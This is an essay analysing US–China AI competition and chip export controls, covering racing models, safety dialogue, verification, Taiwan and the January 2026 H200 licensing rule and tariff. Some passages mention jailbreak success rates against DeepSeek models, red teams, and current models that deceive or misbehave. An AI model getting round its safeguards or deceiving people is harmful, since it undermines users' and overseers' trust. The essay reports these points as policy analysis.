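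Finally, the race happens only once and the teams can't make agreements. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that the firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. If that is right, two hostile governments might still slow down, provided both believed the danger was great enough.

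### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, which counts against more openness. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows neither capability gains too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile, but a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

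In some cases, however, disaster is more likely when teams keep their capabilities secret. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements.

By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in their model. Presumably this is because a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is holding back too. The two results are compatible, because information about capabilities can make an unrestrained race more dangerous and still be necessary for an agreement to slow down.

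This is a reason to be careful about what information the two countries share. Telling a rival how to test a model for dangerous behaviour is different from telling it how good your latest model is.

### Sharing warnings and methods

Knight and Singer (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an article for Foreign Affairs. They want the two countries to discuss how to look for risks without disclosing the specifics of what they find. For example, American and Chinese experts could compare ways to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that worked.

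The United States would benefit if Chinese developers built better safeguards into their models, because someone in any country could use a poorly safeguarded model to plan a cyberattack. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 model followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) worked on DeepSeek's models 94% of the time and on comparable American models 8% of the time.

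They cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international backlash, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that people pass on to their children, and set up a national ethics committee. This shows that outside pressure and scientific contacts can change Chinese rules. However, China gave up no obvious military advantage by banning such experiments, and restraint in AI could require it to give up much more.

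In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Sheehan (2026) argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's precautions will assume it takes none, which gives them an excuse to race. He doesn't expect American officials to trust Chinese claims, but he thinks an expert can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and how to test for it. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" because each country would act in its own interest without waiting for a binding agreement.

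There is some evidence that people in China want to discuss AI safety. Mallaby told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations about AI during an eight-day book tour in 2026, and that people kept bringing up safety before he did. But his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration, and Mallaby doesn't claim that his trip was a proper survey. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) provides some firmer evidence, noting that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

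However, safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Developers make models behave better by training them on human ratings of their answers, but the same method can teach a model Communist Party ideology. Tests of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which especially help developers who are short of chips.

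Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to have a technique that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable. That seems reasonable, but nobody can estimate those percentages reliably in advance. RAND would rather start with less technical topics such as incident reporting, where China already has rules that the United States might learn from.

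RAND also describes how, during the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Years of contact between experts had made that possible, and the lack of such contact hindered similar help for China and Pakistan. This is a good reason to keep scientists talking before anyone has a specific agreement in mind.

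A chip ban could undermine these exchanges politically, even though none of them requires selling AI chips. A column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. It isn't surprising that some people in Beijing suspect this after years of American export controls in the name of national security.

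### Checking an agreement on separate hardware

If the two countries agreed to limit dangerous training runs, each would want to verify that the other was complying. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, explains in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) why this is harder than verifying compliance with nuclear arms control. Missiles and warheads leave detectable signs, but algorithms are hard to count, and their full capabilities are even harder to determine.

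Brundage and Werner expect verification to rely on tracking computing power, because chips are easier to count than algorithms and frontier training needs a lot of chips. Separation could make this tracking somewhat harder. If Chinese data centres used Nvidia's accelerators, sales records would give the United States a rough idea of how many they had. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool helps to detect smuggling, and a similar tool might help inspectors. If China uses only Huawei's chips, American officials lose both the sales records and the chance to use such a tool.

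But inspectors might not lose much without Nvidia's sales records, which would cover only the chips Nvidia sold. China would still be making others, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and data centres anyway. China would also want to check American data centres, and selling it H200s doesn't help with that. China might not accept monitoring through American hardware either. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20.

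Two countries can agree on arms control without buying from the same supplier. The United States and the Soviet Union built their own weapons, yet in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Separate hardware probably makes an AI agreement more intrusive and slower to negotiate, but not impossible.

### Taiwan and the cost of war

If Chinese companies depended on Nvidia's chips, an invasion or blockade of Taiwan that stopped TSMC's factories would hurt China's AI industry as well as America's. Under a complete ban that worked perfectly, shutting down TSMC would cut off most of the American supply of advanced accelerators but take none away from China. On this argument, more effective controls give Beijing less reason to leave the factories alone.

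Supporters of the controls should take that uncomfortable result seriously. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims more broadly that the American approach risks triggering a conflict. Brundage and Werner also think escalation over AI could lead Beijing to speed up plans to invade Taiwan or to attack bottlenecks in chip production. But their concern is Chinese fear of American AI, not lost trade. If Chinese leaders thought American AI threatened their rule, buying some older Nvidia chips would do little to reassure them.

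The trade argument is also weaker than it looks, because accelerators are a small part of what China would lose in a war. Huang puts the Chinese market for accelerators at $50 billion a year, but China exported more than $3.5 trillion of goods in 2024, and a war over Taiwan would endanger much of that trade and the shipping that carries it. Accelerators may matter out of proportion to their price, but it is hard to believe that they would determine whether a government that has claimed Taiwan since 1949 goes to war. Some of the mutual restraint that Mukherjee describes would also survive, because America would still need China's critical minerals.

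Trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Interdependence is a decent argument against complete decoupling, which would remove many of the economic costs of war at once, but a much weaker argument for selling China any particular chip.

### Open trade or open talks

People who worry about separation disagree about the export controls. Huang wants both chip sales and dialogue. Sullivan wants senior officials to discuss AI risks while the United States tries to stay ahead. According to Brookings, Sullivan called the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales "nuts".

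Mallaby told The Wire China that he wouldn't give up export controls unilaterally but would consider loosening them in return for a safety agreement. Under his proposal, the US and Chinese governments would review models before release and stop dangerous ones from being released with open weights. He thinks other countries would have to go along, since none of them has an independent supply of AI technology. Huang wants open models to stay available, so he and Mallaby disagree about safety policy even though both support talking to China.

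Mallaby is willing to trade the controls partly because he thinks they achieve little, since China is only about six months behind. His colleague Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House, told him that the chip shortage would hurt China more as AI needed more computing power. If McGuire is right, Mallaby's bargain would give up the controls just before they became more valuable.

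The two Carnegie researchers oppose loosening chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Singer thinks Washington should refuse any "chips for safety" deal. Sheehan says American officials should walk away if looser controls are all that China wants from talks. He argues that safety work takes continuous effort, and that a government that promises it only as a concession will do it badly.

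This objection is convincing for internal testing, since a company can test superficially and outsiders may not notice. It is less convincing for Mallaby's main demand, because everyone would know within hours if a Chinese company published the weights of a dangerous model. But by then it would be impossible to recall the weights or any chips the United States had already delivered. Washington could reduce its risk by licensing the chips in small batches and stopping after a violation, but it would still have to decide how many to send before it had any evidence that China would comply.

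## The national-security case for controls

People who support export controls on security grounds worry about which governments will have the most powerful AI, and they think chips are the best way to influence that. Dario Amodei has made the argument at greatest length. In January 2026, as the Trump administration opened the way for H200 sales, he said in Davos that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasted Huang's December testimony with a sentence from Amodei's statement on open-weight models, which Anthropic published on 27 July: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

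The nuclear comparison doesn't help much in judging the argument, because most uses of a chip are harmless. The argument rests on several separate claims, and some supporters of controls rely on only one or two of them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, for example, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial and that America's lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", ABC News reports. He was arguing for restrictions on machines, and he belongs to the administration that licensed the H200.

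### The input China can least replace

According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data for building frontier models, but not enough chips or the revenue to pay for them. The US has little influence over China's talent or energy supply. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) therefore told the Senate that access to chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, called compute China's "principal chokepoint" in congressional testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026. He added that the advantage would last only if American and allied policy preserved it.

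DeepSeek seemed to refute this in January 2025, when it came close to the best American models and reported a training cost of about $6 million. That result made it natural to ask why chips matter. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* answered with an argument about how companies use efficiency gains.

In his example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If an American company can spend $100 million and a Chinese company $10 million, and someone discovers a method that gets four times as much out of each dollar, the Chinese model improves from 40% to about 52% and the American one from 60% to about 72%. The gap stays at 20 points because both companies spend the saving on a better model.

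An efficiency gain therefore closes the gap only if the trailing company can keep it secret, but DeepSeek published its methods. Anthropic's paper adds that discovering such methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. As AI systems do more of this research, a shortage of chips should hurt even more.

Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute should be about 20 months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in compute at roughly sixteenfold, which would put China two years behind. Yet Chinese models are only about six months behind. Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing national totals, since American companies divide their chips among many projects and customers. Anthropic attributes much of it to smuggled chips, chips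 rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, compute matters as much as Amodei says, but blocking chip sales alone provides only part of the benefit.

In 2025 he was fairly relaxed about smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and he thought the controls weren't designed to stop quantities that small. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips, and thought purchases of $10 billion or more would be hard to hide. This became less reassuring in 2026, when prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad openly. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute article, argues that Washington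 can't claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes like these.

### Military, cyber and police uses

The same AI chips can process insurance claims or satellite photographs, which is why some members of Congress want to treat them like weapons. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for playing war games on an Xbox, but that they concerned "the future of military warfare". His committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licences for chips above one level of performance and forbid sales to China above a higher one, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would also let Congress block individual licences, much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. By July, its supporters expected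 to get it into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks's office.

The most persuasive military example is hacking. Drones need factories and trained crews as well as software, but a model that finds security flaws can be useful the day it is finished. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can combine the flaws it finds into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Amodei has also suggested that sufficiently advanced AI could make the other side's computer systems transparent, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*.

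Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability in weeks. That is plausible for hacking, but armies usually take years to change how they fight, and a model that works in a demonstration may be unreliable in a war.

The surveillance argument is that authoritarian rule has always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else. AI could do some of that work, so a government would depend less on the loyalty of its police. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. The New York Times reported in 2020 that a computing centre in the region's capital used Intel and Nvidia chips to process surveillance footage. This shows that the government wants automated surveillance and has used American hardware for it, but also that China could do a lot of this before the controls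 began, with chips much worse than an H200.

### What the public record shows

Anthropic says that the People's Liberation Army is buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive hacking. The company doesn't say in its paper how many such systems exist or how well they work.

There is some independent evidence. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had advertised a combat-support vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology, and researchers linked to the military had filed patents that mentioned Nvidia's A100. Reuters couldn't establish whether those chips had reached China before the United States restricted them. Earlier, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were able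 to identify 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them.

These records have weaknesses. A tender shows what a military unit wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received, and a patent may describe something nobody ever built. Secret programmes presumably leave fewer traces. Amodei wrote in July that the most dangerous model might be one a lab trained in secret for the military and the security ministry. He could be right, and the lack of evidence can't count against his view if the model is secret, but he needs some other reason to believe it.

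In remarks posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Mast said that when American chips go to Chinese companies, "I jump to the conclusion" that they also go to military use. He reasoned that civilian and military users need the same compute. Huang drew the opposite conclusion in July 2025, when he told CNN that the Chinese military wouldn't rely on American technology because Washington could cut it off. The purchase records are evidence against Huang's claim, at least for the period before the controls.

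Still, 97 chips fit in a van, and no plausible export control could keep so few from a determined army. The documented military uses therefore do little to justify a ban on large sales. The case for such a ban depends on uses that need thousands or millions of chips, such as training a frontier model or running huge numbers of copies of it, and there is much less public evidence for these uses.

### Checking a promise after delivery

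The United States could in principle sell chips on condition that the buyer never uses them for military purposes, but a buyer can keep the chips where it promised and still put them to military use.

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the accelerators and check their serial numbers, but she can't see what they calculated last week. The operator's records might show that a customer used 5,000 chips for a month, but the operator can edit those records, and a military customer can rent chips through a front company. Even an accurate log of the calculations wouldn't show what they were for, because training a model to find flaws in a company's own software looks much the same as training one to attack someone else's.

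A finished model is also easy to move because its parameters fit on a few disks. A lab can train it in a civilian data centre and give the army a copy without handing over any chips. American officials need the commerce ministry's cooperation even to carry out inspections in China.

EconoTimes reports that Nvidia is extending its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software to cloud providers outside the United States, covering more than 100,000 chips. Software that tracks a chip's location can show that someone has moved it, but not whether the customer is using it to design medicines or missiles.

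A Chinese buyer may not be free to keep a promise about how it will use the chips. In House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, noted that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. A company that wanted to refuse the army access might have no legal way to do so, which is a stronger reason to doubt end-use promises than suspicion about the company's motives.

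### How many AI agents a country can run

The number of chips a government has limits how many copies of an AI model it can run at once, though most discussion of AI competition compares countries by their best models. According to Analytics India Magazine, Amodei told Bloomberg in Davos to imagine 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, all under one country's control. A country with the same model but a tenth of the chips could run only about ten million copies.

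By a rough calculation, Amodei's 100 million AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) might need five million H100 chips. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. If memory delays hold an H100 to a fifth of its full speed, or 200 trillion operations a second, it can produce 1,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 20 agents if each works at 50 tokens a second. Frontier models may be considerably larger or smaller, but if two countries ran the same model, its size wouldn't change the ratio between the numbers of agents they could run.

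The argument about running models, unlike the one about training them, holds even if Chinese models catch up, because a lab that steals or copies an American model still needs chips to run it. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argued in 2025 that America's real advantage was its total compute, and that the narrowing gap between the best models obscured this. If so, chips suited to running models, such as the H20, would be worth restricting too. Amodei was already calling for a ban on the H20 in January 2025.

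A weakness of this argument is that armies may not need many AI agents. A few thousand might find most of the flaws worth finding in an enemy's software, and drones usually run small models on their own chips. Governments can also give the military priority in using the country's compute. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, and China devotes half of its compute to military work, the United States would need to devote about 3% of its own to match it.

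Amodei wrote in 2025 that at equal levels of AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military applications. He concluded that equality would be dangerous, but the same reasoning means that even a large American lead in chips might give the United States only a small military advantage. Export controls probably limit how widely China can use AI across its economy more than they limit its best-funded military projects. Economic growth also affects military strength, but only over years.

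### What a lead is supposed to buy

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that if China obtained millions of chips, it and the United States would both have extremely powerful AI, and China's manufacturing and military focus might then put it ahead overall. If China couldn't obtain them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help build better ones. He said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's medical and scientific benefits.

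Amodei also considers two equal AI powers less stable than two nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows it would suffer terribly in a war. According to The News International, he fears that with AI each side might believe it could win.

By 2026 Amodei was putting more emphasis on safety. Cutting off the supply of chips "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly", he told Axios, in an interview reported by Finviz. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently and so gave researchers little to study. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave researchers another year or two before AI became critically powerful, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously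 wrong.

The proposal has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to include authoritarian countries. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down without China. If the lead is six months, they can lose at most six months before China catches up. Anthropic thinks stricter controls on chips and distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave much more room to slow down.

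ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some support for this plan. Chinese labs learn a lot by following American ones, so they would slow down too if American labs gave them less to follow. Suppose distillation and similar methods save Chinese labs about six months of work. If American labs keep each new model private for six months longer, Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. This suggests even a modest lead might allow a useful delay, especially if China remains short of chips.

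The case for a ban depends on when the critical period comes. If it comes in the next few years, a ban could keep China short of chips during that period. If it comes in 2040, China will have much longer to build its own supply, and the United States may have given up sales and goodwill for a lead that disappears before it is needed. Someone who agrees with Amodei about China but expects slower progress could reasonably oppose a complete ban.

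Anthropic also expects a lead to strengthen America's position in negotiations. But a ban that Washington would never lift gives Beijing nothing to bargain for. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America should use the threat of throttling trade to encourage a mutual one. That threat works only if China would get some relief by showing restraint. Amodei's advice never to sell powerful chips may be right on military grounds, but it leaves America less to offer in negotiations.

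### Spending the lead on speed

A lead makes it easier for a country to be cautious, but does not ensure that it will be. Armstrong and colleagues assume in their racing model that the leader wants to survive, so it uses its advantage for safety, but a real government may not think that it is in danger. According to Kumari, Trump opposed a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks had earlier estimated that America was only six to nine months ahead, and concluded that "every month counts". Officials who think like this would probably use a bigger lead to try to get further ahead.

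Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agrees with Amodei about export controls, has the same worry about Anthropic. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he reads Amodei's January 2026 essay as essentially affirming the company's commitment to racing.

Amodei argues that the lead has to come with rules. In September he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators before any law required it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that Amodei's newer essay, from December, proposes a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. This is some evidence that one company will give up a little speed, but it doesn't show that its American rivals would give up enough to matter.

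The reply is stronger as a comparison between having a lead and having none, because a government with no lead would be afraid to slow down even if it wanted to. But supporters of controls who oppose domestic safety rules can't fairly claim to be gaining time for safety.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Huang isn't the only critic to mention what Anthropic stands to gain. After the September essay, Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was also ahead in the American race, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown agreed while Anthropic was ahead could help keep it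 there. A ban on sales to China might also leave more of TSMC's capacity for chips that American AI companies want to buy.

In July, Amodei replied to a related accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban on Chinese open-weight models to protect its business. He pointed out that he opposed such a ban, which he wrote would shield American AI companies from competition without dealing with his main security concerns. This is a fair point, since a company interested only in profit would have had good reason to support the ban. He has also been rude about the policy of Nvidia, a major investor in Anthropic according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). However, opposing one protectionist measure doesn't make him disinterested about another, and he strongly supports action against distillation, which would protect Anthropic's products more directly.

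Amodei's commercial interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't easily check. For example, Anthropic is a main source for how much Chinese labs gain from distilling its models. Amodei's view that extremely powerful AI is close also makes both his company and the controls look more valuable. But readers don't have to trust Anthropic to see that an army can use a data centre, and Mast, Moolenaar and Rubio don't sell AI models.

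### Provoking the hostility they guard against

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead. Beijing has reasons to make such complaints whether or not it believes them. But Zvi, who supports the controls, also thinks that describing the situation in aggressively adversarial terms is unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

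Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. If a lead in AI is decisive, China has reason to fear an American one, and if it isn't, the controls protect less than their supporters claim.

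Supporters can answer that China's leaders wanted an AI-equipped military and a domestic chip industry years before October 2022, and that selling them H200s wouldn't have changed their minds. They can add that a weaker China might be resentful but would be less able to act on it. This is a reasonable defence of keeping some lead. Amodei's 2025 description of the prize as a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage" is harder to defend, because a Chinese official who read it would have trouble believing the footnote in which he offered to share the benefits.

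## Selling older chips under licence

In December 2025, the Trump administration adopted a policy between a ban and open trade, under which the United States sells China limited numbers of chips that are a generation or two old. The chips should be good enough to keep Chinese developers on American technology, but too weak and too few to let China catch up.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the idea to CNBC in July 2025, when the administration was about to allow H20 sales again. He said the United States wouldn't sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, but wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This combines Huang's argument about developers with Amodei's argument about compute. It can work only if there is a chip that Chinese companies want and the United States can safely sell.

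### The decision of December 2025

In early November 2025, days after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump told CBS that China could deal with Nvidia but not buy the most advanced chips, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. In exchange, the US government would receive a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. The deal excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips.

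Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a more strategic reason. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), he said export controls should change with technology and that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

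The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), adds the security aim of ensuring that China's advanced computing capabilities don't exceed those of the United States. Like Huang's principle of serving American buyers first, this aim would let China nearly match the United States.

### What the January rule requires

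Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for a chip that Nvidia ships to China straight from Taiwan or for one that goes to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring each chip into the United States before sending it to China.

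To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The second limit covers memory bandwidth, one of the things TPP doesn't measure. Both limits are just above the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two existing products, and it didn't explain in the rule why a chip with a TPP of 20,000 is safe to sell and one with 22,000 isn't.

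Under the volume cap, an applicant must show that total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what American customers have received for use at home, counted from the chip's first sale in the United States to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, China and Macau could receive 500,000 in total, even if the Americans bought theirs two years earlier. The cap stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. A chip made only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, would have a cap of zero, so Nvidia can't use this route to sell another chip of that kind.

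The cap is less generous than it looks because it applies to one kind of chip rather than to a country's total computing power. Suppose American customers have a million H200s and three million Blackwell B200s. Half a million H200s would give China only about 6% as much computing power as those American chips provide. But they might still increase China's own computing power by a large percentage, which BIS did not limit.

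The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Read strictly, this condition is hard to meet when TSMC is short of capacity, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes. It is much easier to meet with chips already in a warehouse. The condition mentions foundries but not memory makers, although the H200 uses high-bandwidth memory that could go into other accelerators.

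The checks on buyers are the longest part of the rule:

- The chips can't go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to companies on the Entity List, and those parties can't use them remotely either.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
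- If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to users whom the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

The last condition could matter a great deal to Alibaba, which sells cloud services and also publishes open-weight models. Read literally, it would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before releasing an open-weight model trained on H200s. That would undermine Huang's argument about open Chinese models. The condition would also be difficult to enforce, because outsiders usually can't tell which chips a company used to train a model.

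The checks also don't keep out every company with military ties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list doesn't automatically make a company a military user under BIS's definition, so the approvals may have been consistent with the rule.

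Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test chips from every shipment. It must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, checking TPP, memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of links to other chips. This should catch an exporter that ships a better chip than it declared.

### The 25% tariff

The government collects its share when the chips enter the United States, not when they leave for China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why Trump's "fee" became an import tariff. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, which Trump signed on 14 January, imposes a 25% duty on certain advanced chips. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority*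 (2026) lists the H200 and MI325X among them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff. Customs authorities often refund duty on goods that an importer later sends abroad, but the proclamation rules this out. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that are only passing through the United States. Nvidia would owe $5,000 on an H200 with a declared value of $20,000.

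The tariff does not improve security, because it does not change what the chip can do. It also makes Nvidia's chips more expensive relative to Huawei's, which works against the aim of keeping Chinese customers. And it gives the US government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

### How many old chips equal a new one

The memory figures in this table are from Nvidia's published specifications, and the TPP figures are calculated from its stated speeds without sparsity.

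| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | H200s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Hopper) | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| H200 (Hopper) | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 1 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 22 | 8.9 |

About seven H200s match three B200s in TPP, and about nine match one Rubin. The Rubin figure is the least certain because Nvidia advertises a higher speed for running models than for training them. At the higher speed, one Rubin would match nearly 13 H200s.

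These ratios understate the difference for some work. The B200 calculates twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because the numbers are half as long. The H200 has no 4-bit mode, so a developer whose model tolerates 4-bit numbers gets about 4.5 times as many operations a second from a B200 as from an H200, rather than 2.3 times.

Larger numbers of weaker chips also have to exchange more data with each other. Nvidia sells Blackwell in racks of 72 chips joined by very fast links, while an H200 server usually joins eight, and traffic between servers is much slower. The weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, too. An H200 uses up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, but matching one B200 with H200s takes about 1,600 watts. China has plenty of electricity, so this matters less there than in Virginia.

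TPP can exaggerate the difference between older and newer chips when they are used to run models. To produce a token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H200 can do that about 69 times a second, the B200 114 times and Rubin 314 times. By this measure, 1.7 H200s equal a B200, and 4.6 equal a Rubin. The H20 produces 57 tokens a second, over 80% of the H200's speed, with only 15% of its TPP. In practice, an operator serves many users at once and reuses each fetched parameter for all of them, so arithmetic speed also matters and the true ratio is often between the memory-speed ratio and the TPP ratio.

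### Too much computing power

Supporters of controls object that a buyer can make up for using older chips by buying more of them. If the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May were all H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 390,000 B200s or 100,000 Rubins. Tencent's 150,000 could in theory train the 100-billion-parameter model described at the start in a little over a day. A run a hundred times as large would take about four months. According to Lau and colleagues, none of the approved chips had shipped by May.

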